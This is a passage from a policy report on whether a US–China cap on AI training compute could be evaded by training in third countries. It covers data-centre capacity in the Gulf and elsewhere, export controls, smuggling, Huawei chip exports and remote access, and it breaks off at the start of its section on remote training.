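The schedule has slipped a little. In December 2025 The National (2025) quoted a promise that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues) reported that by September the builder, G42's subsidiary Khazna, was promising the fourth quarter.

G42 has some advanced chips. In November 2025 the United States approved the export of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi company. By July 2026, when Washington lifted its restrictions on selling such chips to the Emirates, only a "first batch" had reached G42, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Core42, part of G42, sells inference (running finished models for customers) from Abu Dhabi, according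 to Computer Weekly.

Stargate UAE also seems to be mainly for inference. Oracle is one of the partners, and its chairman, Larry Ellison, said that the finished one-gigawatt cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the Emirates to the most advanced models. But the same chips can train models if the connections between them are fast enough. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as large as Grok 4's, would take about 57 days if it used all of the first 200 megawatts. The Emirates could therefore host such a run soon after the first buildings open, if G42 and OpenAI agreed to it.

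Saudi Arabia has more in operation than that, but far less than it plans to build. Humain, owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, wants 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and 6.6 by 2034. Its Nvidia cloud had 1.1 megawatts running around the start of September 2026, and customers were using more than 90% of it, according to Sharikat Mubasher (2026). That much power would supply about 1,400 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's ratio of chips to power for Abu Dhabi. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses the cloud to speed up government services, Middle East AI News reported.

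Humain also rents out chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival. AMD (2026) announced in August that a cluster of its MI355X chips in Saudi Arabia was serving customers, who could use it for training as well as inference. Humain's chief executive said the company would deploy 13,000 AMD chips in 2026, according to Middle East AI News. In rated performance, each MI355X equals about two and a half H100s, so 13,000 would equal roughly 33,000 H100s, just enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. It may be the largest such cluster running in the Gulf. However, AMD's head called it an inference cluster, and few developers have trained very large models on AMD chips.

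Other Saudi deals have shrunk or have yet to produce a working site. In November 2025 Amazon (2025) announced up to 150,000 AI chips for a data centre in Riyadh. It more recently promised up to 50 megawatts by 2028, though it may add more later. A modern AI chip needs nearly two kilowatts, including its share of the server, so 50 megawatts would power perhaps 25,000 to 30,000 chips. Fortune (2025) described a deal for a 500-megawatt Saudi site for xAI.

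Some of the demand for Humain's computing comes from the United States. In October 2026 Humain planned a smaller addition of 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing, 50 of them for an American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The customer's name is not public. Fifty megawatts of current chips would be about 63,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than seven weeks.

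### What the Iran war did to Gulf sites

Iran's war with the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, made data centres a military target. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Satellite images showed damage to two in Bahrain in July, and Amazon's cloud customers in the region still had disruptions in September.

Iran has threatened Stargate UAE too. In April its armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the site. The location is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters the Emirates would probably build the rest of the five gigawatts across the country instead of on one campus. Officials were also considering air defences, underground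 buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

Spreading the campus out would do little harm to inference, since each building can serve its own customers. It would make the largest training runs harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and distance slows those exchanges. But the first gigawatt should still be mostly in one place, and it alone could exceed any ceiling now under discussion.

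The war raises costs as well. One estimate put the price of $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million, nineteen times the price before the fighting. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the returns on a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. Before they allowed for the war, the Emirates was the most profitable place to build, just ahead of the United States. If the war delayed construction by six months and moderately raised building and insurance costs, Emirati returns would fall to 1.7% below American ones. With a one-year delay and larger cost increases, they would be 7.8% below, and the Emirates would rank sixth.

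Those losses would matter to a cloud company choosing between Abu Dhabi and Texas, but less to a developer escaping a cap, because the cap would rule out Texas. The developer would still risk losing the hardware in an attack. Training could resume from a saved copy, but Epoch AI puts the cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion.

The Middle East Institute argued that the attacks had not scared investors away. But an adviser to data-centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that only local investors were undeterred, while foreign ones were split, with some preferring to wait. Foreign companies matter most because they bring the chips and most of the customers.

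### India, Britain, Malaysia and South Korea

Europe 2031 counts three announced sites in India with a combined five gigawatts, as much as in the Emirates. India's own developers have only modest computing power available today. In 2025 the Indian government said that a national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, had arranged cheap access to about 38,000 chips. These are of several kinds and belong to many cloud companies, so they would be hard to combine for one training run. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, received 4,096 H100s in an early allocation to train a model for Indian languages. In 90 days those chips could do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is thirteen times MIRI's proposed ceiling but only an eighth of 10²⁶.

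Britain's best-known public machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, is about the same size. It opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100, and researchers use it to train models and do other science. OpenAI announced a British Stargate site the same year, but Fattah and colleagues reported in 2026 that the company had pulled back from foreign Stargate sites other than the Emirati one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

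Britain has unusually good researchers, but many of them work at Google DeepMind in London, which belongs to an American company and trains on Google's chips. A cap on American companies wherever they operate would apply to DeepMind, and its researchers would have to leave to help a British rival.

Malaysia, by contrast, has large data centres but no leading developer. Epoch AI lists two sites in the southern state of Johor among the large AI data centres outside the United States. Both belong to DayOne, a Singapore company that began as the foreign arm of a Chinese data-centre operator. If either site had 50 megawatts of current chips, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks. Older chips would take longer. Neither Isambard-AI nor Sarvam's chips could complete that run in a year. Malaysia's data centres serve mostly foreign customers, some of them Chinese, so the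 country is a more likely place for offshore training than for displacement.

South Korea has the strongest developers of any third country, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues included it among American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and four Korean companies. If enough of them went to one site, South Korea would have both a capable developer and enough chips to train above a high ceiling, which no third country has now.

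The table shows what several sites could train in 90 days if they ran nothing else. The Saudi row assumes that Humain installs all 13,000 AMD chips.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Most it could train in 90 days | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam's chips, India | 4,100 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Allocated in 2025 |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,400 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Running |
| Humain's AMD chips, Saudi Arabia | 33,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | At least partly running |
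| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | 253,000 | 7.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Expected in December |
| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | 2,021,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Expected in 2028 |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,475,000 | 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Running |

Every site in the table could exceed a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP within days. At 10²⁶, the only third countries with large enough sites are the two Gulf states, plus Malaysia if its sites are as large as they seem. No known site in a third country could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 90 days until Stargate UAE grows beyond its first phase.

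### How long a new site would take

A country without a large enough data center would have to build one. The largest data centers take less than two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but most of them are American. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a major operator would typically take in each country to get from project approval to running chips.

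| Country | Typical time |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (before the war) | 22 months |
| United States | 24 months |
| United Kingdom | 34 months |
| South Korea | 40 months |
| Germany | 42 months |

These figures exclude the time spent finding land and getting the first planning permits, and individual projects vary widely. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 megawatts after 13 months. The American company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a smaller data centre there. The usual obstacle is electricity. In much of Britain a new site can wait five years or more for a grid connection, although developers can sometimes avoid the queue by generating their own power.

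Speed matters more to data-centre owners than almost anything else. In the same study, a one-year delay cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, which exceeded the cost of doubling its electricity price. A developer moving training abroad to avoid a cap would therefore favour places with power and buildings ready, such as Abu Dhabi and perhaps Johor.

A cap could make waiting less damaging, because capped rivals would not pull as far ahead in the meantime. But a Korean developer that spent 40 months on a site would have to believe the cap would last that long. If the cap collapsed after two years, the site would be an ordinary data centre in an expensive location where development is slow, although its owner could still sell inference from it.

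### How better training methods shrink the job

While a country builds the capacity to host frontier training, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that this requirement halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range of five to 14 months for the halving time implies a yearly factor between 1.8 and 5.3.

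If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, a run that needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 2.2 × 10²⁵ after the 34 months that a British site typically takes. About 7,000 H100s could do that in 90 days, and Isambard-AI could do it in four months. Britain might then be able to match a model like Grok 4 without the new site.

More recent work suggests that small sites gain less from this progress than the average implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Those innovations explained less than a tenfold gain of the 22,000-fold gain the earlier work implied for 2012 to 2023. Most of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, above all the switch to the transformer.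 A developer with 5,000 chips might therefore improve much more slowly than one with 500,000.

The cap might also slow progress if American and Chinese companies, which do much of the research, stopped publishing it or had to stop doing it, as MIRI's draft would require.

Even rapid progress would not necessarily put a third country ahead. Under a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, a British run of 2.2 × 10²⁵ would fall within the limit, so an American company could legally use the same methods with more than four times the computation. The British developer would lead only if it could exceed the ceiling. In 90 days, it could use Isambard-AI to perform 17 times the computation allowed by a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would need well over a year to exceed a ceiling of 10²⁶.

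The falling compute requirement is a bigger problem if the cap is meant to stop anyone from reaching a particular dangerous ability. Suppose a model with that ability would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. If the requirement fell to a third each year, a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would permit the training everywhere in just over two years, and in less than four years Isambard-AI could do it in a 90-day run. Each time the ceiling was lowered to prevent this, more sites would be able to exceed it.

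### Whether the hosts would want the work

The Emirates have the most to offer and are eager to become an AI power as their economy moves away from oil. They have committed so much electricity to the campus that, at full size, it could use the equivalent of a quarter of current national demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. After investing so much, the government would want customers to fill the site.

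Defying Washington to host frontier training would be very risky for the Emirates. The chips at Stargate UAE and most of the technology around them come from American companies. In return for that access, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres. DW cites a report that they had severed those ties in 2023. They also rely on the United States for defence, which matters more now that Iran has attacked data centres on their soil.

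State-backed Gulf funds are also important investors in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, and would gain little by helping a rival overtake those companies. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners. If it does, a cap on American companies would apply to it directly. The Emirates have kept some alternatives open, since MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has put more money into a data centre near Paris for Mistral. But they would have trouble replacing American developers with their own. Only about 15% of the country's AI specialists were educated there, by one estimate cited in Just Security, and many of the others might leave if the war continued.

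The Emirates are therefore a good place for offshore training that Washington tolerates and a poor one for training that it opposes.

Saudi Arabia has similar ties to the United States but less money to spare than it once had. The Saudi company Humain hopes to supply 6% of the world's AI computing by 2034, which would put it third behind the United States and China. It sought outside money as the kingdom cut spending (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*), which would make a large foreign customer more welcome. But even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to talk more about applying AI than about training new models, and the kingdom still needs American permission to buy the best chips.

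Malaysia and Brazil would probably decide whether to host a forbidden run on commercial grounds. Brazil hopes to attract up to $370 billion of data-centre investment over ten years, with tax breaks for sites that use only renewable power. Either country would earn some rent from one large run, but could lose the supply of American chips on which all its other data centres depend. Neither has a leading developer that would gain from the model itself.

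India is the least likely to accept rules that Washington and Beijing wrote without it. It never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose exception for five nuclear powers it considers unfair, and it built its own weapons despite decades of restrictions on nuclear trade. A two-country council that could overrule everyone else on AI would invite the same objection, and a stronger one because India has a border dispute with China. But India depends on American chips, and American companies are behind some of its largest planned data centres. For now, India has no site that could exceed a high cap, even if it refused to sign, but its start-ups already have enough chips to exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

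Britain supports international rules more openly than the other potential hosts. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that the world could be close to AI that improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

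This is a change of tone from February 2025, when an earlier British government joined the United States in refusing to sign a much vaguer declaration at an AI summit in Paris. Seeking the Compact would be awkward for Burnham if Britain were hosting a run that the United States and China had both banned as too dangerous. But British law might not prevent the run. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so if a developer applied to build, the government might have to rely on persuasion or on powers under older laws.

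The announced outline of the Compact does not limit the amount of training. A developer could disclose its risks, admit independent testers, keep humans in charge and still train far above a US–China ceiling. The disclosure rules could still reveal large runs in countries that had not joined the cap, but how many they revealed would depend on which countries signed the Compact. India, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Brazil belong to the G20, but Malaysia and the Emirates do not. Britain would therefore have to bring in the Emirates, which has the largest site under construction, by a route other than the G20.

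## Whether chip export controls can stop a build-up in third countries

The Emirates can supply land, electricity and money for a data centre, but they can't make the chips, and no other country can make them entirely alone. Chip export controls therefore look like the most practical way to enforce a cap outside the United States and China. How well they would work depends largely on how many chips third countries already have and whether Chinese manufacturers would replace the chips that the controls block.

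### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia's engineers in California decide how to arrange the transistors on a chip (an H100 has 80 billion), using software from a few mostly American companies. Nvidia has no factory for advanced chips, so it sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan.

TSMC builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it and etches the pattern into the surface. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that can print with it. A wafer spends roughly three months in the factory.

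AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, because a processor can work only as fast as it receives data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of this memory. TSMC usually joins the processor and memory into a single package, and other companies, many of them Taiwanese, build the packages into servers.

| Step | Leading companies | Where they are based | Main Chinese companies |
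|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Printing machines for the finest layers | ASML | Netherlands | None in commercial production |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Naura, AMEC |
| Light-sensitive coatings | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan | Several smaller companies |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC |
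| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT |

A cap on the United States and China would leave several essential steps in chip production in places that had not signed it. South Korea comes closest to having its own supply of AI chips. Rebellions, a Korean start-up, designs chips that Samsung makes and combines with its own memory. But Samsung's factories need Dutch, Japanese and American machines.

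### How American law covers a chip made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule gives Washington authority over most of this chain. A chip made in Taiwan that exceeds set performance limits falls under American export law if its makers used certain American technology or software, or if the factory uses important equipment derived from them. The Taiwanese exporter then needs a licence from Washington to ship the chip to any destination on the restricted list, even if it never passes through the United States.

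The performance limits use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main control starts at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips that pack their computing power into a small area.

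The case of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, shows how powerful the rule can be. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers when the US government extended the rule to chips of Huawei's own design in May 2020. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei and stopped shipping to it that September. TSMC had little choice, because it could not have run its factories without American machines.

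The rule once applied to advanced AI chips only if they were going to certain countries. The Biden administration extended it worldwide in January 2025, and the Trump administration kept that change in November 2026 when it removed most of the surrounding regulation, as Morrison Foerster noted. A chip going from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi or Seoul is therefore already under American jurisdiction. To use the rule to enforce a cap, Washington would only have to require licences for more destinations.

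The United States would still need help from other governments. American officials cannot search a Taiwanese warehouse or question a Korean exporter without permission. In 2024, researchers who opened a Huawei AI processor found a component that TSMC had made, apparently for an intermediary. Chip factories must now presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless its designer is approved or they can show otherwise. This rule would also make it harder for an Emirati developer to quietly order a chip of its own design from TSMC.

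Washington has mostly bargained with the countries that supply chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML send an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. When the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own. Those controls target China, so both governments would have to decide whether to refuse machines to a new factory in India or the Gulf as well. Japan and South Korea would also have to accept limits on their own developers' chip supply.

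### The plan to ration chips worldwide

The United States once wrote a rule to ration AI chips across most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule also covered model weights.

The rule divided the world into three groups. Companies from 18 partners, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence after certifying how they would use them. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained almost entirely excluded. Every other country had an allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its allocation doubled.

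Buyers in a country could get more chips than its allocation allowed, because small orders did not count against it and a company that passed a security review received a separate allowance in each country where it operated. The table shows these limits in H100s, along with the largest training run those chips could do in 90 days if they were all in one place.

| Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | H100s | Largest 90-day run |
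|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders in a year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| One country, through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| One country that gave assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| One approved company in one country, late 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | 8.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

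These limits would have been far too loose for a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. A country's basic allocation could supply enough compute to exceed that cap, and a single buyer's small orders could exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ several times over. The bureau had a different aim, and set the allowances for approved companies about a year behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need, raising them as the frontier moved. A fixed cap would need a much smaller allocation that stayed fixed too.

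The partner list would have been a larger problem, because it exempted countries with capable developers of their own, such as South Korea and France. The rule would therefore have restricted the Emirates, India and Malaysia, where offshore training is the main worry, but done little to prevent displacement.

It also limited how much American companies could build abroad. A company that wanted general permission to build data centres around the world had to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States. No more than a quarter could be outside the United States and its 18 partners, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 7% is 70,000, enough for a training run of 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The company's foreign sites could therefore still have exceeded the ceiling.

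To buy chips without a licence, a company in a partner country had to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing to train a closed model above the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This provision could be useful to people drafting a cap because it shows that the US government can attach a training limit to chip sales. For a cap, the promise would also need to cover the buyer's own training runs.

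### What Washington did instead

The US government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Chip companies and several American partners had protested against the rule.

The bureau has been slow to replace the old rule. It sent a new rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It formally rescinded the old rule only in November 2026, in the regulation that also restricted remote access by Chinese companies. No new worldwide allocation has replaced the old one.

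In January 2026, Washington made it easier to sell chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Officials now consider each application separately. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and sales of any product to China cannot exceed half its sales to American customers.

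The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies that want the same chips elsewhere. After the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, some exporters were unsure whether they still needed a licence for such sales. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that they need one for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, wherever the buyer operates. The law firm Crowell & Moring traced the requirement to November 2023 on its blog, CM Trade Law.

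A Chinese company may therefore find it easier to get an H200 for Shanghai than for Kuala Lumpur. That would suit a two-country cap, because the cap would apply in Shanghai and inspectors might be able to visit the chips there. American policy does not similarly encourage American companies to keep their chips at home.

Over these two years Washington often changed its mind about how many chips China should have, but it was more consistent about third countries, where it mostly wanted American companies to sell more. When the bureau announced the November rule, it said the United States was committed to promoting "the global adoption of American technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). Enforcing a cap through chip exports would require limiting those sales instead, and chip companies might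 have more reason to resist this than in 2025, because the cap could already have reduced their orders at home.

The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to preserve a technological lead by limiting American companies' foreign sales, so its critics could argue that the lost sales would weaken that lead. A government that had signed a cap because it believed larger models were too dangerous to allow at home would have a stronger reason to refuse sales abroad. The history is good evidence that Washington can write such controls quickly, but it gives little reason to think Washington would keep them once its partners and chip companies complained.

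### Chips that have already arrived

Export controls affect the supply of new chips much more than the use of chips already installed. The bureau's guidance of 31 May, for example, required licences for new sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but until further notice it allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they had.

The effect of export controls therefore depends heavily on when they begin. If shipments to Stargate UAE stopped as its first buildings opened, seven-eighths of the two million H100-equivalents planned there would never arrive. The chips already there could still do 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two weeks, or 10²⁷ in just under four months. The full site could do 10²⁷ in two weeks. Stopping shipments that early would greatly reduce the number and size of forbidden runs the Emirates could host, but it would not prevent the first one.

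How long the installed chips stay useful depends on how quickly they fail. If a site starts with N₀ chips and loses a share d each year without replacing them, the number left after t years is:

N(t) = N₀ × (1 − d)ᵗ

Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024 gives a rough value for d. The company used 16,384 H100s, and faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the main training run 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have a fault each year. Some of the faults needed only a restart, so the rate of permanent loss was probably lower. But older chips are likely to fail more often, and a site under embargo would run short of cables, pumps and network switches.

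If the first phase of Stargate UAE lost 9% of its chips a year, its stock would take 22 years to fall below the 32,000 chips needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20% a year it would take nine years, and at 30% about six. Cloud companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, partly because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. That reason would matter less to someone evading a cap, who could not buy the newer chips. An installed stock would probably remain useful for forbidden training for at least five years, and perhaps ten.

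Better training methods would also make the chips more useful. If methods improved threefold each year, a site that lost 20% of its chips every year could still do 2.4 times as much training as the year before. Because a large site would not wear out fast enough to offset these gains, an embargo has to begin before the site exists or be combined with inspections of the chips inside.

The US government keeps some control over chips after they are sold. A chip covered by American law generally remains covered when its owner resells it, and the government could forbid American companies to repair it or update its software. Such a ban would raise the failure rate and make large training runs less reliable, but it would not stop an owner with skilled engineers and spare parts from broken servers from using the chips.

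### Smuggling and the people who look for it

Most estimates of chip smuggling concern China. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $31,000 a chip, that would be roughly 5,000 chips.

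If 140,000 H100s were in one place, they could do a run of more than 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Smuggled chips rarely end up in one place, because they pass through many middlemen to many buyers. Even so, the middle estimate suggests that the embargo on China, the strictest the US had, let through enough chips in one year for several forbidden runs.

How well export controls can prevent a build-up depends heavily on the level of the cap. The 320 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP fit into 40 standard servers weighing about five tonnes in total, which one lorry could carry. A 10²⁶ FLOP run of the same length would require smugglers to make 100 such deliveries undetected. Newer chips may be harder to smuggle because Nvidia sells many of them in liquid-cooled racks that weigh more than a tonne each and need specialists to install.

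A cap would also change the routes that chips take. Smugglers now buy chips in places like Singapore and Malaysia and send them to China. Under a cap, those countries could become the destination, and some of the sellers might be American or Chinese companies that no longer needed all their chips. The United States would have to monitor used chips leaving its own ports as well as new chips leaving Taiwan.

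The bureau has few people for this work. In 2025 it had one export-control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Investigations can also become political. In November 2026 House Democrats requested records on whether officials had mishandled the Megaspeed case, an investigation in Singapore into the diversion of Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

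Nvidia has developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to exchange messages with the company's servers. If the US government made such checks compulsory for new chips, officials could notice when a large batch left the country it was sold to. The checks would reveal less about a legal buyer who kept the chips in that country but used them for a forbidden training run.

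Smuggling alone probably could not quickly supply a third country with enough chips to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, at least if customs officials in Taiwan and the main trading ports cooperated. Export controls would be close to useless for enforcing a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP without inspections.

### Huawei as a second supplier

A country that Washington refused to supply could try to buy Chinese chips, but so far China has exported very few. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei had spent more than a year looking for foreign buyers for its Ascend AI chips without completing a known sale by late August 2026. The company had offered customers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia only a couple of thousand chips, and these were its second-best model because it could not make enough of the best one.

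That August, Huawei offered to build data centres for the Egyptian government with 2,008 Ascend chips, including 1,408 from its newest series for training. Stan compared all 2,008 to a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips. If that means 400 chips, each as powerful as two and a half H100s, they could do about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. That would exceed MIRI's ceiling but reach only 3% of 10²⁶ FLOP.

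The American response probably increased how much computing Egypt will get. The State Department tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that Egypt announced a 200-megawatt data centre built on Nvidia technology soon after Xi visited Cairo in September. Huawei's chips would have needed only a few megawatts. The announced price of $1 billion would not fill 200 megawatts with Nvidia's current chips, since the same capacity in Abu Dhabi costs $7.6 billion. But even half of the $1 billion would buy chips equivalent to about 16,000 H100s.

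Malaysia's government may become the first to choose Huawei openly. In September Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a $494 million project meant to give the country more control over its data, but had not yet signed anything (reprinted in Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). The 910C has roughly 80% of an H100's rated speed. If Malaysia spent the entire budget on these chips at the H100's price, it would get about 16,000 of them, enough for a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Huawei's head of cloud computing in Latin America has said that the company is also considering sales there (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026).

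Washington has tried to discourage such purchases. In May 2025 the bureau warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend 910 chips risked breaking American export law, because it presumed that their makers had used American technology without permission. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, pointed out that no government had yet tested the warning by publicly refusing to comply. The threat is serious for a country like Malaysia, whose data centres depend on American chips, but it would be weaker against a country that Washington had already cut off from them.

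Huawei's main difficulty is production. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would stay in China. Bloomberg later reported that the company hoped to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. SMIC, which makes them, has no extreme ultraviolet machines, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce. Huawei plans to start selling a better chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027 and is developing its own memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine and that the government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028. Until China solves these problems, the American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines will also limit how many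 chips it can export.

### If Beijing had to withhold chips too

Huawei exports so little partly because Chinese developers want nearly everything it makes. A cap could change that by reducing their need for training chips. Suppose Huawei makes 600,000 chips a year, each worth 0.8 of an H100, and sells a tenth of them abroad. Foreign buyers would receive the equivalent of 48,000 H100s a year. A single site with all of them could do a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A cap that didn't cover exports might therefore make Huawei the supplier that third countries now lack.

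If the agreement required both governments to refuse chip sales to countries outside it, Egypt could not use a Chinese offer to get a better one from Washington, and Washington could not justify a large sale by warning that Huawei would otherwise make it. American officials would no longer have to threaten Malaysia over a sale by Huawei, because Beijing could refuse the company a licence.

Each power could check some of the other's compliance without special access. A large shipment of Ascend chips would be difficult to hide from American intelligence once installed in Malaysia, and China could watch for new Nvidia sites in the Gulf. Small shipments would be harder to detect. Exports through a foreign subsidiary or a contract factory could cause disputes, so the agreement would have to cover companies by ownership as well as by location.

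Beijing could put pressure on other countries too. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, which are metals used in chipmaking equipment and many electronics. These requirements resembled the American foreign direct product rule. In November, after talks with Washington, China suspended them for a year. If it used such requirements to support a cap, a Korean or Japanese chipmaker that supplied forbidden projects could face pressure from both governments.

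China would want something in return for giving up these exports. Huawei would lose the chance to establish itself abroad, while Nvidia would keep selling to the 18 American partners if Washington exempted them again. Beijing would probably insist that the same limits apply to South Korea and Britain as to Egypt and Malaysia. It might also ask Washington to lift the controls on chipmaking machines; in Geneva in 2024, it sought relief from export controls. If Washington agreed, Huawei could make many more chips, and the cap would depend much more on China's promise not to export them.

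## Whether remote access lets companies train abroad without moving

A developer that cannot buy chips abroad may still be able to rent them there and use them remotely. Chinese companies have done this in South-East Asia for several years, and the United States began to restrict it in November 2026. The restrictions do not stop American companies from doing the same.

### How training on rented chips works

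Suppose Alder rents 32,000 H100s near Abu Dhabi for 90 days, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Its engineers in California first send over the training code and data. Seventeen trillion tokens of text take up roughly 70 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in about 16 hours.

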